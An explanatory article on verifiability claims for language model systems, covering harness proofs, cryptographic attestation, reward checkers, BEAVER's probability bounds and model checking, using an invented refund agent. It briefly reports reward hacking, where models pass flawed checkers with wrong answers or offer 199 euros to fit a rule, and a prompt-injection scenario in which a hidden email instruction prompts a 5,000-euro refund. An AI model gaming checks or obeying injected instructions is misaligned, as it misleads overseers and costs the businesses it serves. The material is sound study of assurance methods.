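# What "verifiable" means for large language model systems: procedural guarantees and formal verification

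## What a claim of verifiability is about

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment services, where a bad output can lose money or cause harm, and some vendors advertise the resulting systems as verifiable. Calling a system verifiable implies that somebody can check a claim about it without trusting whoever built it, but the claim and the people who can check it vary widely. Software engineers use "verifiable" for mathematical proofs about programs, cryptographers for evidence of which computation a machine ran, policy researchers for audits and logs, and machine-learning researchers for the answer keys used to score a model during training.

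The strictest use of "verifiable" comes from hardware and software engineering, where people have for decades proved that a chip design or a program meets a written specification. The CompCert C compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel both have proofs of this kind. A language model is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from code that someone wrote, and its answer to the same question can differ from run to run. Any assurance about a system built on such a model has to be about a specific part of the system and a property that people can state exactly.

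### From a prompt to a payment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the response ends. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $G$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_G$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

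$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{G} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A prompt fixes a probability distribution over responses, and a user sees a single draw from it. If a harmful response requires ten unlucky sampling steps, each with probability one half, it occurs in about one in 1,000 conversations. A test of a hundred conversations will probably miss it, but a shop with a million conversations a year will see it about a thousand times.

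The draw also depends on settings outside the network. *Sable* (2026), a cryptographic protocol for proving which response a given model produced, groups them as a decoding policy, which consists of a temperature (which sharpens or flattens the probabilities), a maximum length, and the tokens that end a response. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), another such protocol, needs a longer list that includes the rounding of the weights (the network's learned numbers), the way the software cuts text into tokens, and a rule of always taking the most probable token. Changing any of these can change the same network's response, so a claim about "the model" is a claim about the model with its settings.

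The model's output is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model, passes it data, looks in the response for a proposed action and either carries that action out or blocks it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the model proposes and a small program makes the final decision on anything that affects the outside world. A language model system consists of the model, the harness, and the tools, permissions and people through which outputs take effect.

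In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that answers complaints by email and may pay refunds of up to 200 euros against a valid order number. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and gives the order number. The model's response includes a line proposing a refund of 60 euros against that order. The harness reads the line, looks up the order in the shop's database, checks the amount against the 200-euro limit and calls the payment service.

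### Four objects

The shop could advertise this agent as verifiable on any of four grounds:

1. The model rarely proposes a refund above 200 euros.
2. The harness never pays more than 200 euros at a time, and never pays against an order number that is missing from the database.
3. The reply to this customer came from the model that the shop names, run on the customer's actual message.
4. The 60-euro refund for the kettle met the refund rule.

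"The model rarely proposes too much" is a claim about the model's behaviour over many inputs, and so about its probability distribution over responses. *BEAVER* (2025) uses that distribution directly to compute guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a stated property. Drawing many responses and counting the failures takes less computation and yields a statistical certificate, which is a bound on the failure rate that holds with stated confidence for inputs from a stated distribution.

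The claim about the harness concerns ordinary code and does not depend on how the model behaves. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the model as an adversary that may produce any output. The proof therefore holds for any model, including one that an attacker has taken over.

A claim about which model replied is a claim about the computation that ran. *Sable* sets out to prove a statement that links a cryptographic commitment to the weights (a fingerprint that rules out swapping them later), the decoding policy, the prompt, the generated tokens and a random number from the client. The evidence can be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. It can also be an attestation, which is a statement, usually signed by hardware, of which software and data a machine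 had loaded.

For a single output such as the kettle refund, the evidence comes from a checker, a program that decides whether one output or action meets a specification. Some checkers contain language models. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) passes a completed agent run through six language-model roles, controlled by a conventional program, to produce what it calls an evidence-backed certificate. This certificate is a record with reasons attached that a reader can inspect and replay, but it is much weaker than a proof.

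These claims are about different things, so one can be false while another is true. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in an email and the model proposes a refund of 5,000 euros. The harness blocks the refund, so the claim about the harness holds. The cryptographic proof is also valid, because the named model did produce that proposal. The certificate about the model's usual behaviour doesn't apply, because it was based on ordinary mail, and a checker has no payment to assess. Now suppose the shop's supplier swaps in a cheaper model without telling the shop. The claim about which model replied becomes false, but the harness still enforces its limit.

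### Terms, and the form of a complete claim

Each of these claims needs a specification, a precise statement of the property that the system or component is supposed to have. Five further terms describe what people do with specifications:

- *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually one that a machine checks, that a stated object meets a specification in every case the assumptions cover. Example: a proof that no model output can make the harness send a payment above 200 euros.
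- A *procedural guarantee* is an assurance that a stated step always happens, whatever the model produces. Example: the harness writes a log entry before every payment.
- A *symbolic bound* is a rule in a formal language that limits which outputs or actions can take effect. Example: `amount <= 200 and order_id in orders`.
- *Soundness* is the property of a checking method that whatever it certifies is true, given its assumptions. Example: a sound checker for the refund rule never passes 250 euros, though it may wrongly stop 150.
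- The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold and that nobody has proved. Example: the shop's order database.

A procedural guarantee ensures that a step takes place, but not that its result is good. For example, a guarantee that every refund above 50 euros waits for a clerk's approval holds even if the clerk approves every refund without reading it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, guarantees that the agent returns either an answer that passed named checks or a refusal to answer with a stated reason. How far an accepted answer can be trusted depends on the checks. Procedural guarantees and formal verification overlap, because "the harness always calls the check before it pays" is a property of a program and can be proved.

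Soundness has a slightly different meaning in cryptography, where a lucky forger could always guess a valid proof. *Sable* therefore requires that no efficient prover can get a false statement accepted except with small probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that stops every refund is perfectly sound, but it also prevents the shop's agent from issuing legitimate ones.

How much a proof can assure an outsider usually depends on its trusted base, the parts of the system that the proof assumes are correct. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* assumes that the runtime, the program that executes the agent's actions, is correct, and treats a separately verified runtime as a later improvement. It also reserves formal proof for the few abilities with serious consequences, such as payment, and expects testing to be enough for the rest.

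A complete claim of verifiability has seven parts: the object, the property, the range of cases, the assumptions, the strength (whether the property holds always or with some stated probability), the evidence, and who can check it. The seven parts of each of the refund agent's four claims are as follows.

| Object | The model's behaviour | The program around the model | The computation that ran | A single output |
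|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Proposes no refund above 200 euros | Sends no payment above 200 euros and none without a valid order number | The reply came from the named weights, prompt and settings | The 60-euro refund meets the rule |
| Range of cases | Emails like those in the sample | Every possible model output | One reply | One payment |
| Assumptions | Future emails resemble the sample; model and settings stay the same | Database, compiler and payment service work; no other route to the money exists | The cryptography holds; the proof's arithmetic matches the model's | The order record is right; the checker works |
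| Strength | Fails on fewer than 1 email in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence | Always | Always, apart from a tiny chance of a forged proof | Settled for this payment only |
| Evidence | 3,000 randomly drawn emails, one response to each, without a failure | A machine-checked proof about the code | A zero-knowledge proof | The checker's verdict, the order record and the log |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can draw fresh emails and run the model | Anyone with the code, the specification and the proof | Anyone with the proof and the commitment to the weights | Anyone with access to the records |

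Advertising tends to state the strength of a claim and the evidence for it, but leave out the rest. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells startups that the output of its automated-reasoning product is "mathematically verifiable, not probabilistic". That may well be accurate, but a buyer still needs to know which rules the proof is about, who wrote them, and how an English answer was translated into something a logic program could check.

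### Competing uses of the word

The broadest use of "verifiable" comes from policy research. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Many of their claims concern the developer's conduct, such as keeping to a stated protocol for using data, and their suggested evidence includes outside audits, invited attacks on the system, incident reports, audit trails and secure hardware. They borrow from the assurance cases of safety engineering, which link a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. All four refund claims are verifiable in this sense, and so would be a promise to review every complaint within a week. The definition excludes vague claims, and Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims are often too vague to assess.

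They also distinguish their usage from formal verification, which seeks certainty under assumptions. In 2020 they judged formal verification of machine learning to be at an early stage, because learned behaviour is hard to specify, some models are hard to describe as mathematical objects, and real models were too large for the available methods. They saw more immediate use in the conventional software around the models. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, had already found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in YOLO, a widely used vision program.

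Even researchers who work on agents stretch the formal sense of "verifiable". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classes theorem proving and model checking (an exhaustive search through a system's possible states) as "verification", along with language models that criticise a plan without a formal prover. It classes blocking an action at run time as "enforcement". *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) has "verifiable" in its subtitle and describes software that tests each message between agents against fixed rules as it passes, openly giving up proof over all possible states for speed. This is sensible engineering and amounts to a symbolic bound, but someone who read only the title might expect a theorem.

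In the cryptographic sense, a claim of verifiability is about authenticity. Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* defines verifiability as the ability to prove that a model process, such as producing an answer, was genuine, and treats accuracy as a separate topic. A bank that tested one model for loan approvals, for instance, may want to know that the same model made today's decisions. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) offers a way to confirm that an agent used the prompt, parameters and model it declared, but states that this does not reduce hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods. *Seal, Then Sample* separates the soundness of the proof system from whether the equations inside the proof capture the intended model. Its equations allow a small range of approximation in one step, and nobody has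 proved that every value in that range leads to the same tokens.

The newest meaning of "verifiable" comes from training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project that published an open recipe for refining language models, introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model generates answers, a deterministic function checks each against a known solution or a stated constraint, and training makes the successful answers more probable. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and any other answer 0. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check. On a test of school mathematics, the score of the smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, while the score of the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 percent.

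"Verifiable" here describes the training task and guarantees nothing about the finished model. The checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from a well-known programming benchmark, an attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. In one controlled experiment, the researchers altered a checker so that it also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and after training the rate of correct first attempts fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and showed that what developers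 can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

The shop could train its model this way, rewarding every proposal that cites a valid order number and stays within 200 euros. The model would probably break the limit less often. It might also learn to offer everyone 199 euros, since those proposals would pass the check.

### Computational and semantic verification

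That last failure can happen even if the checker has no bugs, because the checker tests what somebody wrote down, and the shop wanted something else. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs, from semantic verification, which would establish that the output is right about the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. Semantic verification would require a formal description of the world, which Koomullil does not attempt.

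In the kettle example, whether the order exists and whether 60 is at most 200 are computational questions that a program can settle. Whether the kettle arrived broken is a semantic question, and a proof about the harness or the computation provides no evidence about it.

Koomullil gives a more dangerous example from medicine. A decision-support tool splits its recommendation into separate claims and reports that the documents it retrieved support 95 percent of them. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the range for which the drug is suitable, but the drug's official label, which the tool also retrieved, contradicts this. The 95 percent may be calculated correctly, but the specification covers only support and ignores contradiction. A better specification would cover both and block the answer when contradiction passes a threshold, which is the idea behind one of the certificates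 in Koomullil's pilot experiments. Even this computational check relies on a machine-learning component to decide whether a passage contradicts a claim, and it will pass if the retrieved documents are corrupt and the model's answer agrees with them.

Machine-checked mathematics has the same gap. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a small program, its kernel, can check. Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit of five formal proof benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that could not be proved. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which weak specifications during training let models raise their rate of verified programs without implementing the intended behavior.

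The refund rule has a gap of this kind. It limits each payment to 200 euros but not the number of payments, so an agent that pays 200 euros five times against one order satisfies the specification each time. The shop can fix this with more computation, by capping the total for each order. Checking whether the kettle is broken requires a new source of information. If the shop requires a damage report from the courier before it pays, the harness can check whether the courier reported damage, and the courier's records become part of the trusted base.

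## Proofs about the model's own behaviour

The shop's claim that its model rarely proposes a refund above 200 euros is about the network itself. Researchers have been proving properties of small neural networks for about a decade. Their methods don't work on language models without changes, but some of the underlying ideas still apply.

### Verifying small networks

A query in neural-network verification has the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this property". For an image classifier, the set might be every picture that differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and the property might be that the network still classifies the picture as a stop sign. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value can only stay the same or change by one step up or down, there are more than $10^{1400}$ possible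 pictures, so a verifier has to analyse the whole set at once.

Most of these networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Engineers call the second step a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Here is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two such neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

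Suppose the specification is that $y$ is never negative. Bound propagation pushes the range of the inputs through the network layer by layer. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does $h_1$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. These bounds allow $y$ to be as low as 0 − 1 = −1, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The calculation paired the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which can't occur together because $h_1$ is zero only when both inputs are zero, and then $h_2$ is zero as well.

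Better verifiers carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, $h_1$ equals it exactly. As for $h_2$, it never rises above the straight line $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ on this range. Therefore

$$y \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{2}$$

This is closer to the truth but still not a proof. Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y = x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1 > x_2$, then $y = 2x_2$. In both cases, $y$ cannot be negative.

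Every neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about $10^{15}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violating input is quick to check once found, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This is a worst-case result, and a verifier can still be fast when the bounds determine the signs of most neurons without splitting into cases.

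Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools tried to settle 3,618 queries about 553 networks in the field's yearly contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting, much as in the hand calculation, and runs on graphics processors. The tests still include the networks that Katz and colleagues used, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each.

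The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its 18 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture. The inclusion of these queries doesn't show that any tool answered them. Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify. The benchmark devoted to it contains two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers each. They are deliberately shallow and narrow, with one standard component replaced, and they classify about 60 percent of their images correctly. Some image generators in the contest include transformer parts and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. The smallest language model discussed below has 4 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as either classifier.

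Even a successful proof requires trust in the software behind it. The verifier is a complicated program that can have bugs, which is why the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write the second-place tool over two months. Rounding is another weak point, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the network itself runs on approximate numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026, but concede that in borderline cases a counterexample's validity still depends on the software that runs the network.

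### Why language needs a different kind of proof

Slightly darkening a photo of a stop sign doesn't change what it shows, but text has no equivalent small change that reliably preserves its meaning. Changing "refund 60 euros" to "refund 600 euros" adds one character and multiplies the payment by ten, whereas "the kettle came smashed" and "my water boiler was in pieces on arrival" share almost no words and mean nearly the same thing. A verifier can draw a small box around the numbers that represent a sentence inside a network, and the contest includes a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. But most points in such a box correspond to no sentence, and a harmless paraphrase can lie far outside it.

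A language model's output also differs from an image classifier's, because the classifier gives one answer per picture while the language model samples its response at random. *BEAVER* points out that existing verifiers assume a fixed relation between input and output, and can't handle text that a model samples token by token. Almost any response has some small probability, so a claim that the model never does something is usually false. It makes more sense to prove a limit on how often the model does it.

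Proving that a model won't produce harmful text requires a formal definition of harmful text, and no complete one exists. Every method below therefore uses a checker instead, and its theorem is about whatever text the checker accepts.

### Searching the tree of responses

*BEAVER* leaves the network closed and works only with the probabilities that come out of it. For one prompt, all possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a response is complete when the model produces its end-of-response token. Token probabilities multiply along each path. The quantity of interest is the total probability of the complete responses that pass the checker:

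$$P = \sum_{s \ \text{complete}} \mu(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \text{ passes}]$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of response $s$, and the bracket is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody can add up the whole tree. But a partly explored tree already limits the answer, because every response is either one that the checker has judged or part of a branch that is still open:

$$P_{\text{low}} = \text{probability that has passed}, \qquad P_{\text{high}} = 1 - \text{probability that has failed}$$

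Counting every open branch as a failure gives the lower bound, and counting every one as a pass gives the upper bound. The true probability of a pass lies between them, and the gap equals the total probability of the open branches.

Suppose the refund model answers an email with a short line, and the checker fails any amount above 200 euros. At some point the search has reached four places in the tree:

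| Response so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund 60", complete | 0.6 | Passes |
| "Refund 600", complete | 0.1 | Fails |
| "Refund 20", unfinished | 0.2 | Open |
| "Sorry", unfinished | 0.1 | Open |

The bounds are 0.6 and 0.9. The algorithm always continues with the most probable open branch, here "Refund 20", which has probability 0.2. One run of the network (a forward pass) gives the probabilities of the next token: 0.7 that the response ends there, 0.2 that it continues with "00", and 0.1 for everything else. Multiplying these by the branch's probability gives 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02. The finished "Refund 20" passes, so the lower bound rises to 0.74. "Refund 2000" already breaks the rule and adding digits can't fix it, so the search can count that branch as a failure without extending it, and the upper bound falls to 0.86. The open probability has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.12.

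In the experiments, a prompt counts as safe if the lower bound reaches 0.9 and as risky if the upper bound falls below 0.9. Otherwise it stays open. The expansion moves the example from open to risky, which proves that the model breaks the rule on this email more than 10 percent of the time.

The search stops when no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. *BEAVER* proves that expanding the most probable branch first reaches this point in the fewest possible forward passes. Any method must expand every unfinished branch above the tolerance before it can stop. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from, so going in order of probability expands these branches and no others. At any given length, fewer than 1,000 branches have a probability above 0.001, so with a limit of 32 tokens the search needs at most 32,000 passes. In the code test described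 below, it took about 1,100 passes on average.

This optimality applies to reaching a tolerance, which isn't quite the same as reaching a verdict. Two other rules tried on the code test certified more prompts as safe but used 30 to 40 percent more passes. The program also discards very improbable tokens to save memory and adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds stay correct but get a little wider.

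### What BEAVER found, and about what

The researchers ran three tests on five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each test used 300 prompts that combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message and meant to make the model misbehave.

- *Privacy.* The model sees five names with email addresses and then a sixth name. It fails if its reply, of at most 16 tokens, contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked Enron mail archive. An address that the model guesses from the pattern counts the same as one it memorised.
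- *Insecure code.* The model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line known to be insecure. It fails if the next 32 tokens match one of 64 patterns for dangerous code.
- *Toxicity.* The model finishes a provocative sentence in at most 32 tokens. It fails if Detoxify, a separate neural network, scores any part of the reply at 0.5 or more.

The results, as numbers of prompts certified risky, certified safe and left open, were:

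| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verifying one prompt took about two minutes on the two longer tests, and a whole test took less than 25 minutes with 32 prompts running in parallel. Sound bounds are possible on a 70-billion-parameter model, which is much larger than the networks in the verification contest, because the search doesn't depend on the network's internals. A larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't make the search tree bigger.

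*BEAVER* certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method for toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code. For privacy, the two methods certify practically the same prompts, although sampling needs 13 times as many passes. The sampling method is unusual in that it adds up the exact probabilities of the different responses it draws, so repeats add nothing to the total. Someone who would accept a tiny chance of error could do far better by drawing ordinary samples and counting the toxic ones. On an average toxicity prompt, at least 68 percent of Gemma's probability lies on toxic replies, so about 20 of 30 samples would be toxic. If the true rate were 10 percent or less, the chance of seeing that many would be under one in a trillion. The factor of 7.6 therefore measures how much faster *BEAVER* reaches complete certainty, which a practitioner hardly needs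 when toxic replies are this likely.

"Safe" here means only that the model fails at most one time in ten. The shop advertised a failure rate of one in 1,000, and to prove that for even one email, the failed and open probabilities would have to total no more than 0.001. With Qwen3-4B on insecure code, the open probability averaged 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.001 and 0.15 at 0.0001, and each step took five to six times as many passes as the one before. The open probability stays high because the tolerance limits each open branch separately, and there are thousands of tiny branches. Short replies are much easier to check. In the privacy test, the average gap was never above 0.043 and the search needed only 15 to 26 passes. The method would suit an agent that replies with only an order number and an amount, but it might not suit one that writes an apology first.

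Each of these verdicts covers a single prompt. To estimate how common risky prompts are in a larger collection, *BEAVER* draws its 300 prompts from that collection at random, counts those certified as risky and computes a confidence interval for their share. For each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in the privacy test are risky, with 95 percent confidence. The lowest bound for any model is 27 percent for insecure code and 14 percent for toxicity, so the detailed results don't support the introduction's claim that the 42 percent figure holds for all three tasks. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true shares can be higher.

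The certified percentage applies only to the prompts in the collection. For privacy, the collection is 10,000 prompts that the researchers generated from 50 requests, one invented persona and 20 optional extra instructions, which a program inserted at random. The percentage does not estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

The other conditions are the exact weights, the checker, the length limit and the way of drawing tokens. The published results apply to sampling at temperature 1 with the model's probabilities left unchanged, so a company that runs the same model at 0.7 would have to verify it again. *BEAVER* mentions small run-to-run variation in the probabilities that the serving software returned, so that software also belongs to the trusted base.

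A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, so the certificate also depends on the chain. The researchers drew 50 chains for each of ten code prompts and bounded the answer that followed each one. Among chains whose draft code passed the checker, 22 percent for one model and 49 percent for another led to an answer certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the dangerous line and the answer went on to write it, so the mismatch need not mean the model was hiding its intentions.

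A one-sided version of the tree search is enough to show that a model is unsafe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of a harmful response. To find these responses quickly, they compare the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless example replies, take the average difference as a direction, and explore the tokens that point that way. The minimum holds even if the direction is quite wrong, because each harmful response found has a known probability, and missing some only makes the minimum lower.

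This method targets rare harms. In one test with a fixed prompt, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. When ordinary sampling finds no harmful replies, it can't rule out that the rate is zero. But their bound can't show that a model is safe, because a guaranteed minimum of one harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of one in ten. *BEAVER* reimplemented the method and compared it with its own, using the same budget per prompt. The reimplemented method certified fewer prompts as risky in all four comparisons, for example 20 against *BEAVER*'s 47 on toxicity with Gemma. Violations were common on the prompts used, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better at finding rare ones.

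### Model checking

Model checking is an older technique that searches through all the states a system can reach. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text with a tool called LLMChecker. Each partial text becomes a state, and each possible next token becomes a transition with a probability. A user supplies a function that turns text into a number, such as a count of male and female terms, and writes a question in a logic that can express "eventually" and "always". An existing model checker, Storm, computes the answer.

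To limit the number of states, the tool follows only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping once they cover a share α of the probability or there are $k$ of them. The researchers suggest α = 0.9 and $k$ = 3 for Google's Gemma model. The tool puts all other tokens into a single end state, whose text it never examines.

Gross and colleagues describe the results as exact, but this holds only for the trimmed process, which the real model can leave at any step. If the followed tokens cover 90 percent of the probability at each step, they cover only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of the probability of ten-token texts, and about 3 percent for 32-token texts. A computed probability of zero for biased text could therefore mean that all of the bias is in the unexamined part. A simple fix is to count the unexamined probability towards the worst case, as *BEAVER* does. The answer would then be a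 range, often a wide one, but it would be true of the actual model. Model checking adds the ability to ask richer questions, about the order in which things happen in a text.

The approach is more convincing when the model chooses actions in a small world. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, place models in simple games. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, some of which are holes, and moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. A template turns each position into a prompt, the model replies with a direction, and a small program reads the reply. The tool prompts the model for every position the agent can reach, builds a complete chart of what can happen after each choice, and uses the model checker Storm to compute the exact probability of falling in. The models generally did worse than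 conventional programs trained for the same games.

This theorem covers the consequences of the model's actions, which none of the text methods can do, but only within a written description of the world. The result also requires a model with no memory of earlier steps and a fixed random seed, so that the same position always gets the same reply. The proof does not cover the same model run with a different seed. The refund agent could be checked this way if customers filled in a short form instead of writing emails. With, say, 500 prices, 60 possible delivery dates and three kinds of damage, there are 90,000 possible forms, and the shop could run the model on each one.

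### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The tree search doesn't look inside the network, and as a result it covers only one prompt at a time. A proof that starts from how the network works could cover all inputs together. Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. (This is not the Gross of the model-checking papers.) Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's weights, the procedure the network carries out.

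The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes $64^4$, or about 17 million, runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. If we know that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a shorter proof may be enough. It checks how much more attention the larger number in each pair gets, which takes $64^2$ = 4,096 comparisons, then checks the copying separately and combines the results. Where the explanation is only approximately true, the proof has to assume the worst case, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has.

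The researchers tested 102 such proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. An explanation leaves these out, so the proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and the allowances add up.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, did the same for networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier papers led to no useful guarantee, which is a good reason to use the method to test whether an explanation is complete. The method is still very far from verifying language models, because both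 tasks have one right answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all by brute force.

### Impossible or infeasible

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some people argue from this theorem that no method of this kind can ever work, but the argument relies on programs that may run forever.

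A model with fixed weights, a limited input and a limited response always stops. It has finitely many possible prompts and responses, so if the checker also stops, checking every combination would give the exact answer. The search in *BEAVER* would do this for one prompt if someone set the tolerance to zero and let it finish. Even a model that generates text forever can be analysed exactly if its input is only its latest tokens, as in the formal description that Nazeri and colleagues use, because it then has finitely many possible states.

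The obstacle is size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $10^{83}$ responses of 16 tokens, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Whether that makes a proof infeasible depends on what has to be proved. Listing every response is infeasible, but the privacy test reached its tolerance in about 20 steps because nearly all the probability lay on a handful of them. Similarly, the NP-completeness result rules out (as far as anyone knows) a method that is fast on every network, but verifiers can still settle particular cases.

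Undecidability returns when the property concerns what a response would do when run. A model can write a ten-line program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. The program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture since 1742. Although the response is finite, no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. *BEAVER* acknowledges that the security of code is undecidable in general, so its code test looks for 64 textual patterns instead.

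Undecidability also returns for agents. A model that can read and write files without limit can act as the fixed set of rules in a general-purpose computer, with the files as memory. If it follows instructions reliably enough, someone could give it any program to run and tell it to propose a 5,000-euro refund when the program finishes. No general method can then decide whether such an agent will ever propose the refund. Real disks are finite, so the agent has a finite number of possible states, but there are too many to check in practice.

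None of this rules out a proof about one particular system. Rice's theorem applies to all programs, including the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel, yet both have proofs. The theorem only rules out a method that gives a correct yes or no every time, and verifiers avoid it by sometimes returning "don't know", as with an open prompt. Designers can also choose a property that doesn't depend on the difficult part, such as the harness's 200-euro limit.

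## Statistical certificates from sampling

The tree search covers one prompt at a time, but the shop's claim is about all the complaints it receives. To cover them all by sampling, the shop draws emails at random from its mail, runs the model once on each, and counts the proposals above 200 euros. From the count it can calculate a statistical certificate, which is an upper bound on the failure rate for emails drawn in the same way. Sampling needs no access to weights or token probabilities, so it also works on models that vendors offer only as an online service.

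### The bound for zero failures

Suppose the model fails on a fraction $p$ of emails. The chance that $n$ independently drawn emails produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which gets smaller as $p$ grows. The 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

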